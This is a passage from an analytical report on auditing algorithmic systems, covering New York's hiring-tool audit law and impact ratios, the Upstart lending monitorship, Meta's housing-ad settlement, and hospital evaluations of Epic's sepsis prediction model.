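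Interviewees disagreed about how close an auditor should be to a client. Many had audited companies they already worked with, and some early audits came from another department of the employer, on the theory that this was independent enough. One interviewee argued that working closely with clients improved the clients' records and therefore the audit. Another cared about candidates but did not think it was the firm's job to serve both them and the client.

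These are the recollections of those who agreed to talk among the 42 people the researchers invited, so they cannot show how common each practice is. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a policy paper from the same project, concludes that the law failed to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. But it credits the law with establishing a standard test and prompting some companies to take more care over their use of AI generally.

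### The impact ratio

The standard test is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the number selected from each group by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate. Then

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators have long used, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. The ratio alone does not establish whether a tool discriminates, whichever side of 0.8 it falls on.

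The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, while the impact ratio is one rate divided by the other. This matters when few applicants succeed. A tool that advances 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women has a gap of only 0.01 but an impact ratio of 0.5.

Employers may pool their records, and pooling can hide harm completely. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

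| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 for women |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 for men |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1 |

Both employers can publish the perfect pooled ratio, even though a woman applying to A has half a man's chance. This could easily happen if A hires engineers and B hires nurses, and the city's guide does not require the employers in a pool to be filling similar jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they are on.

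Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women do so, which gives women a ratio of 0.92, close to parity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs, where the ratio may differ.

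Missing data can distort impact ratios just as much. In the example where the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, suppose that another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all 20 were women whom the tool advanced, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the share fell to 28 per cent.

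### What employers published

Nobody keeps an official register of the audits, so researchers have had to look for them. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Most came from a list of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

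The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent by email.

An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so these figures don't give a rate of lawbreaking. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

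Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many, if not most, tools on the market break this rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took its report down before the student search began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. These findings are consistent with employers withholding bad results, although Wright and colleagues stress that their data cannot prove it.

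Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Fifty-three per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This share counts audits, whereas the earlier figure of nine in 386 counts individual ratios. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3 per cent of ratios fall below 0.8 at random, a report with 30 ratios has a chance of 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about one half, of containing at least one. The comparison is rough, because one report can hold several audits. Even so, some employers clearly publish unflattering figures, so selective publication can't fully explain the good results.

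The audits varied considerably in quality. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16 per cent used test data; in the rest, the type of data was unclear. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats real applicants. Several employers using HireVue's tools posted reports with many identical figures, possibly because they had pooled their data. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer keeps using the tool.

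### Why silence does not count as bad news

According to an old argument in economics, companies with good results will publish them voluntarily. Suppose five employers have audited their tools and found impact ratios of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If none of them publishes, applicants can only assume that each employer has the average ratio, 0.8. The employers at 1.0 and 0.9 then gain by publishing. The remaining three average 0.7, so the employer at 0.8 publishes too. The last two average 0.65, so the employer at 0.7 also publishes, and only the employer at 0.6 stays silent. Applicants now correctly take its silence as a sign of a bad result. Economists call this process unravelling.

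If applicants could infer a poor audit result from an employer's silence, it would matter less that employers in New York can effectively choose whether to publish. But applicants can only do so if they know that the silent employer has a tool and an audit. Suppose there are also 95 employers that use no tool, and that applicants would regard them as equivalent to a ratio of 0.9. An employer that publishes nothing is now almost certainly one of those 95, and the average ratio among silent employers is about 0.89. The employers at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 all look better by staying silent. The one at 0.9 gains almost nothing by publishing, so even a small cost would keep it silent as well.

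The notice to applicants should prevent this, because someone who knows that a tool will score them can ask where the audit is, but notices were even rarer than audits. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in their searches and often ran out of time, and ordinary applicants have less reason to keep looking.

Publishing also carries a legal risk. A ratio below 0.8 on a public website could help the federal employment regulator or a private plaintiff build a case, and an employer with a good ratio can still be sued. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is the smaller risk. If an employer put its chance of being fined at one in a hundred, even the full $547,500 fine for a year's violation would have an expected cost of only $5,475.

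Applicants would also have to act on what they learn. Many need work too badly to turn down a job because of an impact ratio, and the ratio doesn't show whether the employer's human recruiters would treat them any better.

### Complaints and the Comptroller's audit

The Department has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In its guide, it asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, details of the job, any notice they received, and an explanation of what they think went wrong. Applicants who never received a notice usually won't know that a tool was used, let alone its name, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint.

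In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that judged the Department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the test calls never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. They work for DCI, which sells audits under this law and would gain from stricter enforcement. Most of the test calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools, and the Department had never looked into why it received so few complaints about them.

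The Comptroller also rechecked the Department's review of 32 companies. The Department had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. The Department had largely ignored its written procedures for such reviews and had not consulted the city's technology office.

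The Comptroller's recheck resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that it checked the regulator as well as the auditors. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, and one company could account for several. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review found these problems among employers that had made a visible effort to comply. It provides little evidence about the many that had published nothing.

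The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, proper tracking of complaints, better reviews of audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where needed. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Its statement about non-compliance is unconvincing, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

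It is also unclear whether the Department can investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller believes the law allows proactive enforcement and that the Department rarely uses it.

### Enforcement under a new commissioner

Sam Levine took over the Department in early 2026, after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement. It reports that the mayor has expanded the Department's budget and staff, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

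The Department now has some of the technical capacity it lacked during the Comptroller's review. A new data research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. But that case was about pay, and much of what WilmerHale describes concerns prices, fees and subscriptions. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

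More staff will not help much if the Department keeps waiting for complaints. It would be more useful to ask a random sample of employers that have published no audit results whether they use a hiring tool and how much weight they give its output. The answers would give the first estimate of how many of these employers are acting lawfully.

### An audit that the provider commissioned

In the summer of 2020, three years before the city began to enforce its law, the testing firm pymetrics arranged for a team from Northeastern University to audit its service, though no law required it to. The company claimed that it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it, and retrained models until it found one that passed. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues set out to check claims of this kind.

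The audit examined how the provider built its models, which an auditor working for an employer in New York may never see. A check before deployment cannot show what happens with a particular employer's applicants, who may differ from those in the test. An audit with good historical data is better for that purpose. Neither kind of audit has to establish whether the tool picks good employees, and a tool that chose applicants by lottery would give every group a ratio of 1, apart from chance variation.

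This audit, which pymetrics had paid for and helped to write up, was the one behind the researchers' open letter. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), the academic paper about the audit, has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. The separate audit report lists only the four researchers from Northeastern. In *We're using AI more and more for hiring*, Engler (2021) looked at early public audits of hiring tools and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability.

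Local Law 144 sets the minimum calculation that every auditor must report, so it leaves less room to narrow an audit's scope than pymetrics had.

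## Upstart: a lender and civil rights groups agree on one monitor

Upstart, whose software scores applicants for personal loans, shared the choice of auditor with two of its critics, whereas Pymetrics chose its own. In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor. Upstart is mainly a provider, since banks use its model to make the loans. The applicants are the users. Relman Colfax published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*.

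### A dispute about universities

The dispute began with a black-box test that the Center published in February 2020. The test compared quotes from Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan to refinance student debt. Every applicant was a 24-year-old New Yorker with the same job, income and savings, and only the university differed. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. For a graduate of New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students, the difference was $1,724.

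Upstart replied that the Center had collected the 26 quotes over two and a half months, and that changes in Upstart's model and in the credit report used for the quotes explained about half of the differences. The Center denied that any relevant change had occurred in that time. Even if Upstart was right, about half of the differences remained unexplained, but 26 quotes were too few to show how the model treated Black applicants in general.

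Upstart's answers to questions from US senators were more informative. The company sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by their students' average entrance-test scores, and more than 95 per cent of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. In a review published by Senator Warren's office, the senators objected that such a model assesses applicants by the other students at their college.

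Before the monitor started work, Upstart dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to one minority group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 counts as 10 per cent above average, as does a college outside that group whose graduates earn $55,000. The monitor tested only the revised model, so nobody outside Upstart knows what effect this change had.

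### The terms of the agreement

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) describes Relman Colfax as a "neutral, independent, third-party monitor", but Upstart paid for the work, up to $1.75 million, so it was not a third-party audit in the stricter sense. The usual conflict of interest was still weaker than in New York, because the fee could not depend on the findings, Upstart could dismiss the monitor only for good cause and with written reasons, and both groups had to agree to any replacement.

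Upstart had to provide whatever data and documents the tests required. It could withhold source code and details of its algorithm unless the monitor judged them reasonably necessary. In practice, the monitor received loan records and a list of input variables. It could also train alternative versions of the model, first on a copy and then inside Upstart's systems. Precautions to protect confidential data made this much slower than internal testing.

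Upstart and the two groups had two weeks to comment on each draft report and another 30 days to settle disagreements, after which the monitor made the final decision. But the monitor could not publish how Upstart had performed on any specific test. The public reports therefore state that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 but omit the exact figure, whereas New York's Local Law 144 requires the employers it covers to publish their impact ratios.

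Upstart also promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but the groups could not ask a court to enforce that promise. If Upstart refused, they could only end the agreement, including their own promise not to sue it for discriminatory lending. So although the monitor could overrule Upstart on a report's conclusions, within the limits on publication, nobody could make Upstart follow the recommendations.

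### Testing approvals and prices

US law on discriminatory lending distinguishes treating people differently because of their race from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more. The monitor followed the usual three-step test for disparate impact. It asked whether the model puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and, if it does both, whether another model could serve that need with less harm.

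In its second report, Relman Colfax (2021) describes how Upstart decides on loan applications. An AI model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early. A pricing program converts those forecasts into an interest rate. If the rate is higher than any eligible lender allows, Upstart turns the applicant down.

Outside the mortgage market, lenders usually don't know an applicant's race, so Upstart estimated it from surname and address with a standard statistical method. An applicant with an estimated 50 per cent chance of being Black and a 50 per cent chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. This can obscure real differences between groups. In the extreme case where every applicant had that estimate, both groups would show identical approval rates even if their true rates differed. New York's ban on such estimates would have made this test impossible.

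For approvals, the monitor calculated the impact ratio and treated anything below 0.90 as large enough to matter, provided that chance was an unlikely explanation. That is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The monitor's reason was that the effects of changing an automated credit model are easier to predict than those of changing a hiring process. For prices, it used

standardised difference = (average rate for one group − average rate for the other) ÷ standard deviation of all rates

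and set the threshold at 0.30. If Black borrowers paid 22 per cent on average, white borrowers 20 per cent, and the standard deviation were 8 points, the result would be 0.25, which passes. The monitor gave every applicant the same loan amount and term, so that differences in what people asked for could not affect the comparison.

Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90 in early 2021 and again a year later. Women also did worse than men, but not by enough to cross the threshold. Some groups paid higher rates, but none of the price differences reached 0.30.

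The monitor did not limit the comparison to applicants with similar credit histories. Those histories may reflect the disparity, and holding them constant would assume that no fairer way of using them exists. Other tests can produce different results. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender's loan pricing, used a test based on the profit from each group's loans and concluded that the lender's algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men. Correcting that error would have required including race and sex in the model, which the law forbids.

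The monitor separately tested for proxies, meaning variables that are useful mainly because they reveal a protected characteristic. It found no evidence that any individual variable was a proxy for race or sex. Upstart's variables did predict whether someone was at least 62, as expected, since they include the year of graduation. The monitor therefore trained the model on older and younger borrowers separately. The variables still improved its predictions, so they did more than reveal age. These tests could not rule out proxies that the model creates internally by combining variables.

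### Searching for a fairer model

A less discriminatory alternative is a model with smaller disparities that still serves the lender's purpose. To find one, the monitor dropped different combinations of Upstart's variables, adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, and measured the error and the disparities of each version. It ruled out any version that created a new disparity for another group that was large enough to matter. If every new disparity counted, the monitor could reject a model that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 because it lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

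The monitor then had to decide how much extra error was acceptable. Upstart measures error with a confidential score, where lower is better. It divides its loan records into several parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until it has tested the model on every part. The average error depends somewhat on how the records are divided. Relman Colfax (2022) put the standard error of this average at 10 points, and was willing to recommend a model if its average error was at most 10 points higher than that of Upstart's existing model.

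Two candidates from this third report illustrate the choice:

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

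Profit per loan falls by about 7 per cent under Model 2 and 21 per cent under Model 4, because there are more loans and less total profit. Upstart collects a fee for each accepted loan, so its income would rise at first. Its partners would bear the fall in profit and could take their money elsewhere.

The profit figures are probably too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes the existing model's forecasts are correct. Any applicant whom the existing model overcharged or wrongly refused therefore appears to be a bad risk when another model makes a better offer. The monitor found that all three models predicted too many defaults. When it tested only how well the models identified who would default, leaving out early repayment, Model 2 also did as well as the existing model.

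In another test, the monitor trained a simplified baseline model and a fairer alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests small differences in the error score may not last. The evidence is weak, though, because the monitor had used records up to 2021 to choose which variables to drop, so the 2019 loans were not entirely new to the alternative.

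The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced the existing model before the analysis was complete. The monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the same method to later versions.

### A worked trade-off

How much accuracy a lender should give up depends heavily on the rule it adopts. Suppose a lender can choose among three models:

| | Correct predictions | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
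|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 90% | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| Model A | 89% | 60% | 52% | 0.87 |
| Model B | 86% | 60% | 55% | 0.92 |

If the lender accepts no loss of accuracy, it keeps the existing model. If it chooses the fairest model within 2 points of the best accuracy, it gets model A, and if it allows 5 points, it gets model B. Out of every 1,000 Black applicants, model A approves 40 more than the existing model and model B approves 70 more.

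*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) mentions another possible rule, which requires disparity to fall by at least two points for each point of accuracy lost. Model A passes because it narrows the approval gap by 4 points and loses only 1 point of accuracy. Model B narrows the gap by 7 points but loses 4 points of accuracy, so it fails.

Lenders already use rules of this kind. Some of those interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 to 2 per cent of the best. A firm also has to decide when to stop searching, since another attempt might always find a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure a firm could use to show that it has searched enough.

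### The impasse

Upstart rejected the monitor's 10-point allowance. According to the final report by Relman Colfax (2024), Upstart tests two models on the same records and looks at the difference between them. Suppose the existing model has errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 on five sets of records, and the alternative is 5 points worse on each. The existing model's average error is 1,000, with a standard error of about 7. The alternative averages 1,005, which is within one standard error, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart would reject it because it did worse on all five sets.

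Upstart also argued that its business differs from a bank's because it sells accurate predictions, and the lenders and investors who rely on them are highly sensitive to errors. The monitor replied that a loss of accuracy can be real but too small to matter. Developers tune the existing model to do well on the chosen error score, so a fairer model will usually do at least slightly worse. A lender that accepts no loss would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and the monitor warned that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

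Upstart has the better statistical argument. The monitor's range depends on the number of test sets. Using 15 instead of five shrinks it from 10 points to about 5, even though the lender can tolerate just as much error as before. But Upstart's standard is also hard to defend, since with enough data it would rule out a fairer model over a trivial loss. Upstart generally doesn't update its own model for an improvement of less than one point. By that measure, it could accept a one-point loss, but not Model 2's 4.8. A limit on lost profit per loan would have addressed the actual disagreement more directly.

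The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. No court had decided a comparable case, and regulators use phrases such as "approximately equally effective" without giving a number.

### What happened afterwards

The monitorship ended in March 2024 with this disagreement unresolved. The original schedule provided for seven reports after the first, but only three appeared. Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternatives whenever a ratio is below 0.90. However, citing operating costs, it planned to use its newest search technique only when a ratio was below 0.80, unless the model also overestimated a protected group's risk of default. The monitor did not check how well that technique works.

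Upstart had also proposed a special purpose credit programme that would have offered some applicants lower rates. The law permits such programmes to help disadvantaged groups get credit. The monitor and the two civil rights groups declined to collaborate on the proposal or endorse it.

While the monitor was at work, Upstart had a "no-action letter" from the CFPB, which protected it from federal charges over its lending model as long as it reported its test results. The CFPB ended the arrangement early at the request of Upstart, which wanted to change its models.

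In the final report, Upstart, the two groups and the monitor asked regulators to explain when a lender must adopt a fairer model. In April 2025, President Trump instead signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop checking for disparate impact. In November, the CFPB proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law covering Upstart's loans, does not prohibit disparate impact. The rule would also restrict special purpose credit programmes.

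States can still enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that included failing to test its AI models for disparate impact. Many lenders continue to test voluntarily, but interviewees in *The Fair Lending Model*, published in June 2026, complained that regulators had not given them precise guidance. Upstart accepted a monitor when senators and civil rights groups were pressing it and a federal regulator was reviewing its tests. A lender that expects less federal scrutiny has less reason to agree to one.

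### When the overseer sees only a summary

Relman Colfax could retrain Upstart's model, but many regulators see only a simplified description of a lender's algorithm. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask whether such a regulator should ban models too complex to inspect fully, or permit them and audit a summary.

In their model, the regulator is the principal and the lender its agent. The regulator first sets the rules, including what the audit will cover. The lender then receives data and builds its model. Some lenders share the regulator's aims and others don't, and the regulator can't tell which. After the lender starts using the model, the regulator inspects the summary, and the penalty for failing the audit is so severe that no lender would risk it. Economic conditions may have changed since the model was built, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the lender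 intended it.

A stripped-down version with a single number shows the trade-off. Let the number be the weight that a lender's model gives to education. The lender learns the best weight from its data, while the regulator knows only that it varies with variance σ². A lender with different aims shifts the weight by b. If the harm grows with the square of the error, leaving the lender free costs b². A ban, taken to the extreme of fixing the weight in advance, costs σ² on average. The ban is better only when

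b² > σ²

If σ is 3 and b is 2, the loss is 4 under freedom and 9 under the ban. If b is 4 instead, the loss under freedom rises to 16, so the ban is better.

An audit can reduce b, but a summary designed to reproduce the lender's average prediction as closely as possible may not reveal the shift, because it mostly describes how the model treats typical applicants. A targeted summary covers the areas where the lender's interests conflict with the regulator's, such as what drives the difference in predicted risk between Black and white applicants. If it covers every way the lender would want to distort the model, it removes the distortion and keeps the accuracy, so it is better than a ban.

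If the lender can distort more things than the summary covers, whether the audit is better than a ban depends on how much the lender distorts the rest. Suppose the lender can distort two weights, each with σ = 3, and the audit reveals only one. Banning both gives a loss of 18. The audit is slightly better if the lender shifts the hidden weight by 4, for a loss of 16, but worse if the shift is 5, for a loss of 25.

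Blattner and colleagues also warn against failing a lender purely on outcomes such as approval gaps, because a lender with good intentions would then build an overly cautious model in case conditions changed. The monitor avoided this by treating a low ratio as a reason to search for alternatives. Blattner and colleagues assume, however, that the regulator knows in advance where interests conflict and can punish a lender that fails. At Upstart, the civil rights groups knew where to look but had little power to punish. A better summary would not have ended the impasse, because both sides had seen the figures for Model 2 and disagreed about whether the trade-off was acceptable.

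### Meta's targets under a court's authority

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging discrimination in how its algorithms chose who saw housing advertisements, and the two sides settled. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with the people who actually see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. If women make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience but 42 per cent of viewers, the difference is 8 percentage points.

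In January 2023 the parties agreed on numerical targets. By the end of that year, the difference had to be no more than 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of the covered housing advertisements when Meta compared the sexes, and for 81 per cent when it compared estimated racial and ethnic groups. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results. Meta had to give Guidehouse and the Justice Department the information needed for the checks, and a federal court could settle disputes about what Meta had to disclose.

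Guidehouse had a narrower job than Relman Colfax. It only had to check whether Meta met the targets, because the parties had already negotiated how much disparity was acceptable. Upstart had declined to comply, but Meta could not do so without facing the court. The targets still allowed larger racial differences for almost one advertisement in five, and a user who never saw an advertisement had no way of knowing they had missed it. The settlement had a fixed term, and the court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026.

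## Hospitals test a vendor's predictions against patients' outcomes

Relman Colfax could compare Upstart's predictions with what borrowers later did only because Upstart supplied its loan records. A hospital that buys a predictive system doesn't have to ask the vendor for such data, because its own records contain both the predictions and each patient's outcome.

The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection. It damages the organs and can be fatal, but early treatment improves the chance of survival. The model is part of the electronic record software that Epic Systems sells, which more than half of US hospitals use. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic is the provider, the hospital is the operator, and the patients are the users.

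### The test at Michigan

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and told customers that its AUC was 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone published an independent check. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Karandeep Singh became curious about such products after the University of Michigan's health system, Michigan Medicine, asked Singh to chair a committee on its uses of machine learning. Michigan Medicine had a licence for the sepsis model, so it already had the model's scores.

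In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and co-authors published results from testing Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that they found an AUC of 0.63; guessing would give 0.5.

In the classification Raji and colleagues describe, this was a second-party audit because a customer's staff tested a supplier's product. Such audits often stay private, but the Michigan team published theirs in a medical journal.

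### Counting the alerts

Michigan Medicine set its threshold at 6. The paper reports how many stays involved sepsis, how many produced an alert and how many sepsis cases the model missed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33 per cent. Only 12 per cent of its 6,971 alerts were correct, so staff who checked each flagged patient once would see about eight patients for every case of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation gives this number as 15, which doesn't fit the paper's counts.

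An alert is most useful when staff haven't yet acted. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Of the 1,709 patients whose sepsis it missed, 60 per cent got timely antibiotics and about 684 did not. About 867 patients therefore received late treatment, and the model flagged 21 per cent of them. The 7 per cent that press reports give for this share is 183 divided by all 2,552 sepsis cases.

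Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late. If each check took 15 minutes, finding that patient would take nine and a half hours. A hospital might reasonably spend that much time to catch a case of sepsis, but nurses and doctors who get dozens of unhelpful alerts tend to start ignoring them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's argument that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, and that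 customers could see the model's full formula.

The threshold affects the results in the table above, but Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. At a higher threshold, the model would have caught even fewer cases than the third it caught at 6. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it.

Epic's point about the formula is partly fair, since the formula gave customers something close to white-box access. But somebody still has to compare the scores with outcomes to learn how often the predictions come true in a particular hospital.

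### Why the figures differed

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, and he does not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of two federal health agencies. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, mention another hospital study of the first version. That study identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

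Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, the score rises from 3 to 9 at 12:20 p.m., and the patient meets the clinical criteria at 2:00 p.m. An evaluation that includes every score before 2:00 p.m. counts the 9 as an early warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

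Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine:

| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

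The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a blood lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. The model did no better than guessing before that order. Some of the drop occurred because any model has less data early in a stay. The score of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further.

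All three rows use the same hospital, model and definition of sepsis. Moving the cut-off time alone changed the AUC by more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, so timing could explain that gap even if both calculations were correct.

Patients also differ between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital's patients can also change over time. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in alerts when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. A vendor's test at three health systems therefore cannot establish how well the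 model works at another system, or at the same three a few years later.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data. These changes address the main criticisms of the first version, so the published tests may have influenced them.

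Currey and Tarabichi published the first external test of the new version in 2025. In the emergency department of a hospital that serves many poor patients, it had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old version. Three more studies followed in 2026. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model at four health systems, including Michigan's. Before Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts decided whether to use the model, Dutta and colleagues ran it there and stored the scores without showing them to staff. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it without retraining at three hospitals of the Tufts system near Boston.

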